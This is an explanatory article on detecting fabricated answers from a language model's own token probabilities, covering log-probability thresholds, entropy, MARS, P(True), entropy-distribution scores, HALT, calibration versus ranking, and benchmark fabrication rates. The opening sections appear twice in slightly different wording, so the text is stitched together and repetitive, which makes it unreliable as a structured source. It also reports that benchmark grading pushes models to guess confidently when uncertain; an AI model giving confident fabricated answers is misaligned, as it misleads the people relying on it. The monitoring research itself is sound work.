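# Using a language model's own probabilities to detect its fabricated answers

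## What the monitor does and why probabilities can reveal fabrication

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state as fact things that have no support in what they learned or in the documents a user gave them. Researchers mostly call this hallucination, but that word now covers nearly every way of being wrong, so the narrower term fabrication is better here. A fabricated answer usually reads just like a correct one, so people have looked for other warning signs. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and anyone can ask it the same question many times. A score can be computed from the probabilities or from the repeated answers. A monitor computes such a score for each answer while the model is in use and flags answers that fall on the wrong side of a threshold. It doesn't consult an encyclopedia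 or a human expert, which makes it inexpensive to run but limits what it can catch.

### One made-up answer, from question to flag

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

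When the model gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday, the monitor looks up the probability the model assigned to that date. Kalai and colleagues don't report this probability, so this example assumes it was 1 in 200. Monitors usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which here is −5.3. For Einstein's birthday, the same model might give the right date a probability of 95%, a log-probability of −0.05. If the operator has set the threshold at −1 (a probability of about 37%), the monitor lets Einstein's birthday through to the user and flags Kalai's.

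Once the monitor flags the date, the operator can have the system check it against a reference source, or withhold it and reply that it doesn't know. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) likewise makes detection the first stage of a pipeline whose later stages pick a remedy, such as fetching documents. A monitor with no access to probabilities could have flagged the same date by asking the question three times and checking whether the dates agreed.

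### Where the probabilities come from

At each step a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pesaranghader and Li use the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", with made-up probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". The software draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. This is sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

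p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three options above become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token. A monitor that compares repeated answers therefore needs a temperature above zero, because otherwise the answers will match no matter how uncertain the model was.

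A language model's probabilities come from its training, which has two stages. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, only to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using instructions, human preferences or rewards for good answers. Nearly all the models people chat with have been through both stages. The argument that probabilities can reveal fabrication is clearest for base models.

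### False, unsupported or arbitrary

People call an answer hallucinated for at least three different reasons, and it matters a lot which one a monitor is supposed to detect.

All three birthdays were false, but a fabricated answer can be true. A model that guesses a birthday blindly will be right about one time in 365, and that answer is still made up. An answer can also be false without being fabricated, as when a model repeats a popular misconception from its training text. Such text contains plenty of errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models may replicate them.

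An answer may instead lack support in the documents the model was given. Suppose a user supplies a central bank notice with a policy rate of 5.00%, but the model writes 4.25% because that was the rate when its training data ended (figures from Pesaranghader and Li). The model may well give 4.25% a high probability every time. A true statement can also be missing from the document, which is a serious fault in a summary.

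An answer may also be arbitrary, meaning the model would have given a different one on another draw. OATML, the Oxford research group that developed a score based on the meanings of sampled answers, calls this confabulation in its post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The group tests for it by asking again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random draws) and checking whether the answer changes.

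A probability directly measures only how arbitrary an answer is, meaning how easily the model could have written a different one on another draw. It helps detect falsehoods only because arbitrary answers tend to be wrong more often. OATML warns that its method will miss cases where training has instilled a wrong set of facts, and no score of this kind will catch a fabrication that the model repeats with high probability every time. Correct answers can also look uncertain. If a model is asked to name a French city, ten draws may give six different cities, all of them correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) draws the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from an open or ambiguous question, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The monitor is meant to detect epistemic uncertainty,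 but the probabilities it uses reflect both kinds.

### Why a missing fact should show up in the numbers

Base models are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy, which is a loss of −log p for each piece of training text, where p is the probability the model gave to that text. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39 because its loss is so large whenever the next word is "no". The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies.

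If a model never learned a person's birthday and has no reason to favour any date, it minimizes its expected loss by spreading the probability over the whole calendar. Each date then gets a probability of around 1/365, or a log-probability near −5.9. For a well-known birthday, the model puts nearly all the probability on one date, so its probabilities should show whether it knows the answer. The DeepSeek example fits this, even though DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained model. If a single date had held 90% of the probability, three different answers would have turned up less than 3% of the time.

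Kalai and colleagues make the argument more general. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. They measure a simple form of miscalibration, δ, which is the gap between how often the model's own output lands above a certain probability cutoff and how often real training text does. They then consider multiplying every probability above the cutoff by some factor and rescaling. If that lowered the training penalty, training wasn't finished, since it could have made the same adjustment in a powerful enough model. They show that δ equals the slope of the penalty with respect to this factor, so δ is close to zero for a model trained to a minimum of the penalty. This guarantee is weak because it covers one cutoff and not every level of confidence, but it follows directly from the training objective.

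The same objective also explains why the model makes things up at all. A model that spreads its probability over 365 dates will, when sampled, write down one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often this happens:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often a yes/no test built from the model is wrong on an even mix of true statements and random errors. The test labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a cutoff probability. For birthdays the model cannot know, the test does no better than a coin flip, so its misclassification rate is about one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is close to zero and the error rate comes out near 100%. A corollary is that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least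 about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows an idea from Alan Turing that the share of things seen only once is a good guide to how much remains unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved an earlier version, which left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

Fabrication is not inevitable for every system. A database that answers a fixed set of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else never fabricates, though it predicts text very poorly. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, as OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 showed, so the signal in a finished assistant has to be measured.

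### Why the model answers anyway

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of writing "I don't know", even when their probabilities are spread thin, because of how benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, and nine of the ten popular ones they looked at grade this way. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that writes "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and developers who tune for benchmark scores will end up with the model that guesses.

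"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

This explanation seems right to me about the incentives, but it is supported only by an argument and a survey of benchmarks, not by a training run showing that a change in grading reduces guessing.

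## What the monitor does and why probabilities can reveal fabrication

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state as fact things that have no support in what they learned or in the documents a user gave them. Researchers mostly call this hallucination, but the narrower term "fabrication" is better here because "hallucination" has come to cover nearly every kind of error. A fabricated answer usually reads just like a correct one, so people have looked for warning signs other than the wording. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and anyone can ask it the same question many times. A monitor uses either the probabilities or the repeated answers to compute a score for each answer while the model is in use, and flags answers whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. It uses no encyclopedia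 or human expert, which keeps its running costs low but also limits what it can catch.

### One made-up answer, from question to flag

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn.

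When the model gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday, the monitor looks up the probability the model assigned to that date. Kalai and colleagues don't report this number, so suppose it was 1 in 200. Monitors usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which here is −5.3. For Einstein's birthday, the same model might give the right date a probability of 95%, or a log-probability of −0.05. If the operator has set the threshold at −1 (a probability of about 37%), the monitor lets the Einstein answer through to the user and flags the Kalai answer.

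The operator decides what happens next. The system can check the date against a reference source, or withhold it and reply that it doesn't know. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) also makes detection the first stage of a pipeline whose later stages pick a remedy, such as fetching documents. A monitor without access to probabilities could have reached the same verdict by asking the model the same question three times and comparing the dates.

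### Where the probabilities come from

At each step a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Pesaranghader and Li use the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", with illustrative probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". The software draws one token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. This is sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

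p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the three options above become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token. A monitor that compares repeated answers therefore needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the answers will match even when the chosen tokens had low probabilities.

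A model's probabilities come from two stages of training. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, only to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using instructions, human preferences or rewards for good answers. Chatbots have gone through both stages, but the argument for expecting probabilities to reveal fabrication is simplest for base models.

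### False, unsupported or arbitrary

People call an answer hallucinated for at least three different reasons, and it matters a lot which one a monitor is meant to detect.

All three birthdays were false, but a fabricated answer can also be true. A model that picks a date at random will be right about one time in 365, and it will still have made up the answer. A false answer may also not be fabricated, because the model may be repeating a popular misconception from its training text. That text contains plenty of errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that base models may replicate them.

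An answer may instead lack support in the documents the user supplied. Suppose a central bank notice gives a policy rate of 5.00%, but the model writes 4.25% because that was the rate when its training data ended (figures from an example by Pesaranghader and Li). The model may well give 4.25% a high probability every time. An answer can also include true information that isn't in the document, which is a serious fault in a summary.

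The answer may instead be arbitrary, meaning the model would have said something else if sampled again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post by OATML, the Oxford research group that developed a score based on the meanings of sampled answers, calls this confabulation. The group tests for it by asking again with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random draws) and checking whether the answer changes.

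A model's probabilities directly measure only how arbitrary an answer is, meaning how easily it could have come out differently on another draw. They help detect falsehood only because arbitrary answers tend to be wrong more often. OATML warns that its method will miss cases where training has instilled a wrong set of facts, and any score of this kind will miss a fabrication that the model repeats with high probability every time. A correct answer can also look uncertain. If asked to name a French city, a model may give six different cities in ten draws, all of them correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) draws the standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from an open or ambiguous question, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. The monitor is meant to detect epistemic uncertainty,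 but the probabilities it uses reflect both kinds.

### Why a missing fact should show up in the numbers

The standard training objective for a base model is cross-entropy, which gives the model a penalty of −log p for each piece of training text, where p is the probability the model assigned to that text. Suppose the next word in some context is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that assigns it 0.99 averages 1.39 because its penalty is so large when the word is "no". The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies.

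If a model never learned a person's birthday and has no reason to favour any date, its expected loss is lowest when it spreads the probability over the whole calendar. Each date then gets around 1/365, a log-probability near −5.9. A well-known birthday gets nearly all the probability on one date, so the model's ignorance should be visible in its probabilities. The DeepSeek example is consistent with this, even though DeepSeek-V3 is a post-trained model. If a single date had held 90% of the probability, three different answers would have turned up less than 3% of the time.

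Kalai and colleagues generalize the argument. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so answers given 70% are right 70% of the time. They consider a simple measure of miscalibration, δ, which is the gap between how often the model's own output has a probability above a certain cutoff and how often real training text does. Suppose every probability above the cutoff were multiplied by some factor and the probabilities were then rescaled. If that lowered the training penalty, training wasn't finished, since a flexible enough model could have made the adjustment itself. They show that δ equals the slope of the penalty with respect to this factor, so a model at a minimum has δ close to zero. The guarantee is weak because it covers one cutoff rather than every level of confidence, but it follows directly from the training objective.

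The same objective also explains why the model makes things up at all. A model that spreads its probability over 365 dates will, when sampled, write down one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often this happens:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often a yes/no test built from the model mislabels statements drawn from an even mix of true statements and random errors. The test labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than the cutoff probability. For birthdays the model cannot know, the test does little better than a coin flip, so this rate is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the middle term is close to zero and the model's error rate is near 100%. A further theorem estimates the error rate from the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in that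 data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The intuition comes from Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once is a good guide to how much remains unseen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version, which left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

None of this makes fabrication inevitable for every system. A database that answers a fixed set of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else never fabricates, though it predicts text very poorly. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, so the signal needs to be measured in the finished assistant.

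### Why the model answers anyway

Even when its probabilities are spread thinly across many answers, a model often guesses instead of writing "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones they examined, give one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else. An answer with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts, so developers who tune for benchmark scores will end up with a model that guesses.

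Kalai and colleagues propose to discourage guessing by stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Their explanation that grading encourages guessing is plausible, but it rests on an argument and a survey of benchmarks. They did not change the grading in a training run to test whether guessing fell.

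If they are right, training may remove the hedges from a model's text while leaving much of the spread in its probabilities. The monitor can then detect a warning that is missing from the text.

### Calibration is one thing, ranking another

There are two ways to judge such a warning. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a random fabrication scores as more suspect than a random correct answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

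Here are five invented answers, with confidence scores from two imaginary models.

| Answer | Status | Overconfident model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| B | correct | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| C | correct | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| D | fabricated | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| E | fabricated | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The overconfident model is badly calibrated. All five scores fall in one group, with an average confidence of 0.956 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the ECE is about 0.36. Yet in all six pairings of a correct answer with a fabricated one, the fabrication has the lower confidence. The AUROC is therefore 1, and a threshold at 0.95 separates the correct answers from the fabricated ones. If D had scored 0.975, it would have ranked above C, only five of the six pairs would have been in the right order, and the AUROC would have been 0.83. The flat model has an ECE of zero because its average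 confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores would be useless to a monitor.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration. That is fair for a user deciding how far to trust a single answer, but it understates the value of ranking for a monitor, which can use any threshold as long as the fabrications fall below it. The operator still has to find that threshold using answers already known to be right or wrong. If a new version of the model raises every confidence by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but the old threshold starts letting fabrications through.

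Pesaranghader and Li recommend ECE for exposing models that are confidently wrong, but a high ECE shows only that a model's confidence is too high in general, not which answers are wrong. Operators will mostly have to measure ECE themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases and found that none reported calibration.

### How often current models fabricate

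Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The models get no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if confident (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Only an expert in the field should know the answers, so the results are weak evidence about everyday chat. The current version dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

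The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined or answered only in part, rather than by all questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (correct minus wrong) of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrong. That is over half of the 21% it didn't get right, so even the most accurate model on this test usually gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

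The scoring may contribute to this. A wrong answer loses one point, so by Kalai and colleagues' formula, answering is worthwhile whenever confidence is above 50%. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%), but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). These two effects cancelled out, leaving the models' overall scores level.

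Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch-day announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Neither figure is comparable with the AA-Omniscience rates.

The share of all questions answered wrongly is a more useful figure for a monitor. It is about 12% for Fable 5.2 and at most about 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose rate counts only the questions it didn't get right. Some of those wrong answers will repeat errors in the training data, and the benchmark does not separate them from fabricated ones.

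## Scoring one answer from its token probabilities

The monitor that takes the least compute uses only the answer the user is about to see and the log-probabilities the model produced while writing it. In the birthday example, one number represented the whole date. Most answers are sentences, so the monitor has to combine a list of token probabilities into one score, and its accuracy depends heavily on how it does this.

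### From a list of probabilities to one number

Let p₁, p₂, …, p_L be the probabilities of the L tokens in an answer, each given the question and the tokens before it. The simplest scores are:

sequence log-probability = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L

length-normalised log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L

minimum token probability = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, p_L

The sequence log-probability is the logarithm of the sequence likelihood, which is the product of all the token probabilities. No probability is above 1, so the product can only shrink as the answer grows, and long answers look suspect because of their length. Malinin and Gales (2021) proposed dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, and *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the common practice among probability-based methods. Raising e to the length-normalised score gives the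 geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is one divided by that mean, so it ranks answers in the same order of suspicion.

One invented answer is "The town's first railway station opened to passengers in 1874", where each word is treated as one token. The model gives each of the first nine words a probability of 0.98 and the year 0.20. The table compares this answer with three others.

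| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens: nine at 0.98, the year at 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Thirty tokens: 29 at 0.98, the year at 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Ten tokens at 0.80: loose wording, no doubtful fact | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A hundred tokens at 0.98: no doubtful fact | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

An answer can have a high geometric mean, here 0.84, even though the model gave the one word that matters, the year, a 20% chance. The nine easy words raise the average, and padding the sentence to thirty tokens raises it further. The loosely worded answer has nothing wrong with it, yet it gets the lowest geometric mean of the four. The product also misranks the answers, giving the sound hundred-token answer a lower score than the one with the doubtful year.

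Only the minimum picks out the year in both cases, but one unlikely word can cause a false alarm. If the model opens a correct answer with a word it gave a probability of 15%, the minimum is 0.15 and the monitor flags the answer. Long answers also contain more tokens that might be unlikely, so the length problem comes back.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not how true it is. In *LogitScope*, Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) ran the preamble of the US Declaration of Independence through a small language model, first as written and then with the words in reverse order. Reversing the words destroyed the grammar and raised perplexity from 12 to 1,834. A monitor for fabricated answers has to detect a much smaller change, often at a single token, in text whose perplexity already varies with style and subject.

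### Entropy, and what the top 20 leave out

The scores above use only the probability of the token the model wrote. Token entropy uses the whole distribution at that position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose the written token had a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if one other token had the remaining half, and 2.65 if fifty other tokens had 0.01 each. The written token's log-probability is the same in both cases. To score a whole answer, the monitor takes either the mean or the maximum of the token entropies. These have the same strengths and weaknesses as the geometric mean and the minimum of the token probabilities, respectively.

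Entropy can also miss an unlikely token that the log-probability catches. Suppose the model puts 95% on the correct year, but sampling picks another year that had 1%. The entropy at that position is low because the probability was concentrated on one year, but the log-probability of the written year is −4.6. It makes sense to compute both when monitoring sampled answers.

Computing H exactly requires the probability of every token in a vocabulary that may run to a hundred thousand or more. Commercial services that return log-probabilities usually stop at the top 20. The usual workaround, which Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) set out in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, is to rescale the available probabilities so that they add up to 1:

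H ≈ −Σ rᵢ log rᵢ, where rᵢ = qᵢ ÷ (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₂₀)

Here q₁ to q₂₀ are the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) found in *HALT* that the top 20 held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, so the approximation is usually close.

The estimate from the top 20 tokens is least accurate when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, which is when the monitor most needs it. Suppose that in the railway answer the year 1874 had probability 0.20 and another 80 years had 0.01 each. The true entropy is 4.0, but the top 20 tokens hold only 39% of the probability, and rescaling them gives an estimate of 2.1. No estimate from 20 tokens can exceed log 20, which is 3.0. The estimate for the year is still clearly higher than for the neighbouring tokens, so a threshold on maximum entropy would probably still work, but the monitor can't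 use the estimate to distinguish a model with twenty candidates from one with hundreds.

### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

A model can spread its probability over several tokens because it lacks a fact or because a sentence can be worded in several good ways. Dentan and colleagues give an example of both. After writing "$1,", a model splits its probability between "699" and "499". These make different prices, so at least one is wrong. After "$1,699 with", it splits its probability between "an" and "the", and either word is acceptable. The entropy could be identical at the two positions.

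The problem is worst for open questions. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) show that a model can spread its probability over many phrasings of an opinion while every answer takes the same position. They conclude that token probabilities on such questions mostly reflect differences in word choice.

MARS, short for Meaning-Aware Response Scoring, tackles this by giving more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. Asked which planet is known as the Red Planet, a model may write "Mars is the Red Planet", and only "Mars" answers the question. In place of the equal exponent 1/L that each token gets in the geometric mean, Bakman and colleagues use

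score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × p_L^w_L, where wₜ = 1/(2L) + uₜ/2

The importance uₜ is between 0 and 1, and the importances in an answer add up to 1. Half of the total weight is therefore shared equally, as before, and the other half depends on meaning. To measure importance, Bakman and colleagues delete one phrase at a time and give the shortened answer to a small grading model, with the full answer as the reference. If the grader rejects the shortened answer, the missing phrase was important. They use phrases because the pieces of a name belong together. Once a model has written "Shake", the "speare" that follows is nearly certain, so its probability is no evidence of who wrote *Hamlet*. Running the grader for every phrase would be slow, so they trained a 110-million-parameter model to produce all the phrases and importances in one pass.

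If the year in the railway answer gets all the importance, the year has a weight of 0.55 and every other word has a weight of 0.05. The answer's score then falls from 0.84 to 0.41. The loosely worded answer stays at 0.80 because all its tokens have the same probability, so the two answers are now in the right order.

On real questions the improvement is smaller than that. Bakman and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Compared with the plain length-normalised score, MARS raised AUROC by 0.028 on average and by 0.058 at best. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.75. On 415 medical questions, where answers ran to several sentences, it rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. Weighting by importance works when a question has one short answer and the rest of the sentence adds little to it. MARS needs no examples of fabricated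 answers, and researchers still use it, for instance in *LUMOS* (2026), which traces models' knowledge back to their training data.

Dentan and colleagues approach the same confusion differently, by checking whether the candidate tokens contradict one another. Their method counts which tokens appear next to each candidate in Wikipedia. It treats "699" and "499" as contradictory because they appear in the same surroundings, so one could replace the other. It then computes a kind of entropy that is high only when the probability is spread out and the candidates conflict. Across 16 models and four languages, it came a close second to CCP, an older method that needs a separate model to judge contradictions, and ran at least eight times faster. It did better than CCP on the most suspicious claims. Up to the point where each method had found a fifth of the false claims, its flags were right 78%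 of the time on average, against 69% for CCP. Precision was lower for the remaining four fifths.

### Reading off the probability of "true"

Another way around the wording problem is to make the model's uncertainty show up in a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and called the score P(True). The software first lets the model answer as usual. It then builds a second prompt containing the question and the proposed answer, asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false, and stops exactly where the letter should come next. The model doesn't have to write anything. The monitor reads the two probabilities at that position:

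P(True) = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

The two options are the same whether the model originally wrote "Jefferson" or "It was Thomas Jefferson", so most of the uncertainty about phrasing no longer affects the score. This requires a second, short pass through the model.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this mainly on base models of up to 52 billion parameters, with tasks ranging from trivia and arithmetic to writing code. For the largest model, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. But with no examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. Adding 20 worked examples mostly fixed the calibration but improved AUROC, which measures ranking, much less. A monitor depends mainly on ranking, so it loses fairly little without the examples.

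Judging its own answers was harder for a model than judging answers people had written. This isn't surprising, because the model produced the answer by giving it a decent probability, and the same mistaken association can also raise p(A). Kadavath and colleagues got better results by also showing the model five answers it had sampled to the same question. This helped considerably on short answers and less on code and maths problems, but it requires several generations instead of one. A later section covers how well P(True) works after post-training.

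They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their own answers would be correct. This score, called P(IK) for "I know", requires access to the model's weights and a lot of graded data. They sampled 30 answers to every training question and graded each one. Trained on trivia, the score reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage. After training on that task too, it reached 0.85 there. A score learned from examples may not carry over to material unlike those examples, and HALT has the same problem.

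### Comparing token entropies with a reference

Researchers at JPMorganChase have tried to get more out of token entropy without training a model. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, start from the observation that a mean throws away most of the information in a list of entropies. They collect answers from the model, discard the fabricated ones, and pool the token entropies of the rest. This gives a reference curve F, where F(z) is the share of tokens in sound answers with entropy of at most z. The Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) of a new answer is

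CES = √( F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy) )

and a high score is suspect. Suppose the railway answer has a mean entropy of 0.3 and a maximum of 2.1 at the year. If 70% of reference tokens fall below 0.3 and 97% fall below 2.1, the score is √(0.70 × 0.97), or 0.82.

Villani and colleagues treat this as a statistical test of whether the new answer's entropies could have come from the reference distribution. CES uses the full reference distribution but only two numbers from the new answer. They chose this over the more obvious Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, because they found that it can perform poorly when short answers contain too few tokens.

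They ran ten models on eight question-answering datasets, collected 500 answers for each of the 80 model-dataset pairs, and used GPT-4.1 nano to judge which answers were wrong. When they pooled the tokens, entropies in wrong and correct answers differed significantly in 72 of the 80 pairs. After they removed the difference in means, the shapes of the distributions differed in all 80, but the differences were small, with a median gap between the curves of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about what one would expect if most words in a fabricated answer are ordinary and only a few contain the invented details.

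The practical gain over perplexity is also small. Villani and colleagues give detailed AUROCs for two of the models.

| Dataset | CES, Llama 3 8B | Perplexity, Llama 3 8B | CES, GPT-4o mini | Perplexity, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.621 | 0.601 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.685 | 0.668 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.748 |
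| TriviaQA | 0.719 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 0.622 |

Across all eight datasets, CES beats perplexity in ten of the sixteen comparisons, never by more than 0.021, and the reported standard deviations run from about 0.02 to 0.06. The reference curve also came from the same 500 answers used to measure the AUROC, which may inflate CES's score slightly. The evidence that the shape of the distribution carries extra information seems solid to me, but the evidence that CES turns it into a noticeably better monitor is much weaker.

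That it needs little data is more attractive. The labelled version requires someone to sort a batch of answers into sound and fabricated, but the unlabelled version, which pools them all, performed at least as well. If a fraction γ of the pooled tokens comes from fabrications, the reference curve is off by at most γ plus sampling error, which is tolerable while fabrications are rare. An operator could therefore set it up from ordinary traffic, although choosing a threshold with a known error rate still requires labelled answers.

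Villani and colleagues prove that the test's error rates shrink exponentially as answers get longer, if the token entropies are independent and fabricated answers have a higher mean and maximum entropy. The theorem guarantees little for short answers, and they warn that the method weakens below ten tokens, which would affect answers such as a birthday or a surname.

### Reading the log-probabilities in order

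HALT also keeps the order of the tokens. For each token, Shapiro and colleagues record the log-probabilities of the written token and its 19 likeliest alternatives. They add five numbers computed from these, including the rank of the written token, the entropy of the 20 and the entropy of the alternatives alone. An answer of 50 tokens becomes a series of 50 steps with 25 values each. A small recurrent network, which passes information along a sequence from step to step, processes the series both forwards and backwards. It then averages its output over only the most active 15% of positions, so that the rest of the answer doesn't mask a brief burst of uncertainty, and gives a probability that the answer contains a hallucination. The network has 5 million parameters and does not take the text as input.

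HALT needs about 60,000 responses labelled as hallucinated or not, far more labelled data than the other methods need. Shapiro and colleagues took these responses from existing datasets of chat, question answering, summaries and text written from tables. They tested HALT on those four kinds of task and on six others, five of which involve reasoning or code. Their definition of hallucination includes errors of logic as well as fabrication. In one of their examples, a model counts a carrot as a fruit and then adds up wrongly.

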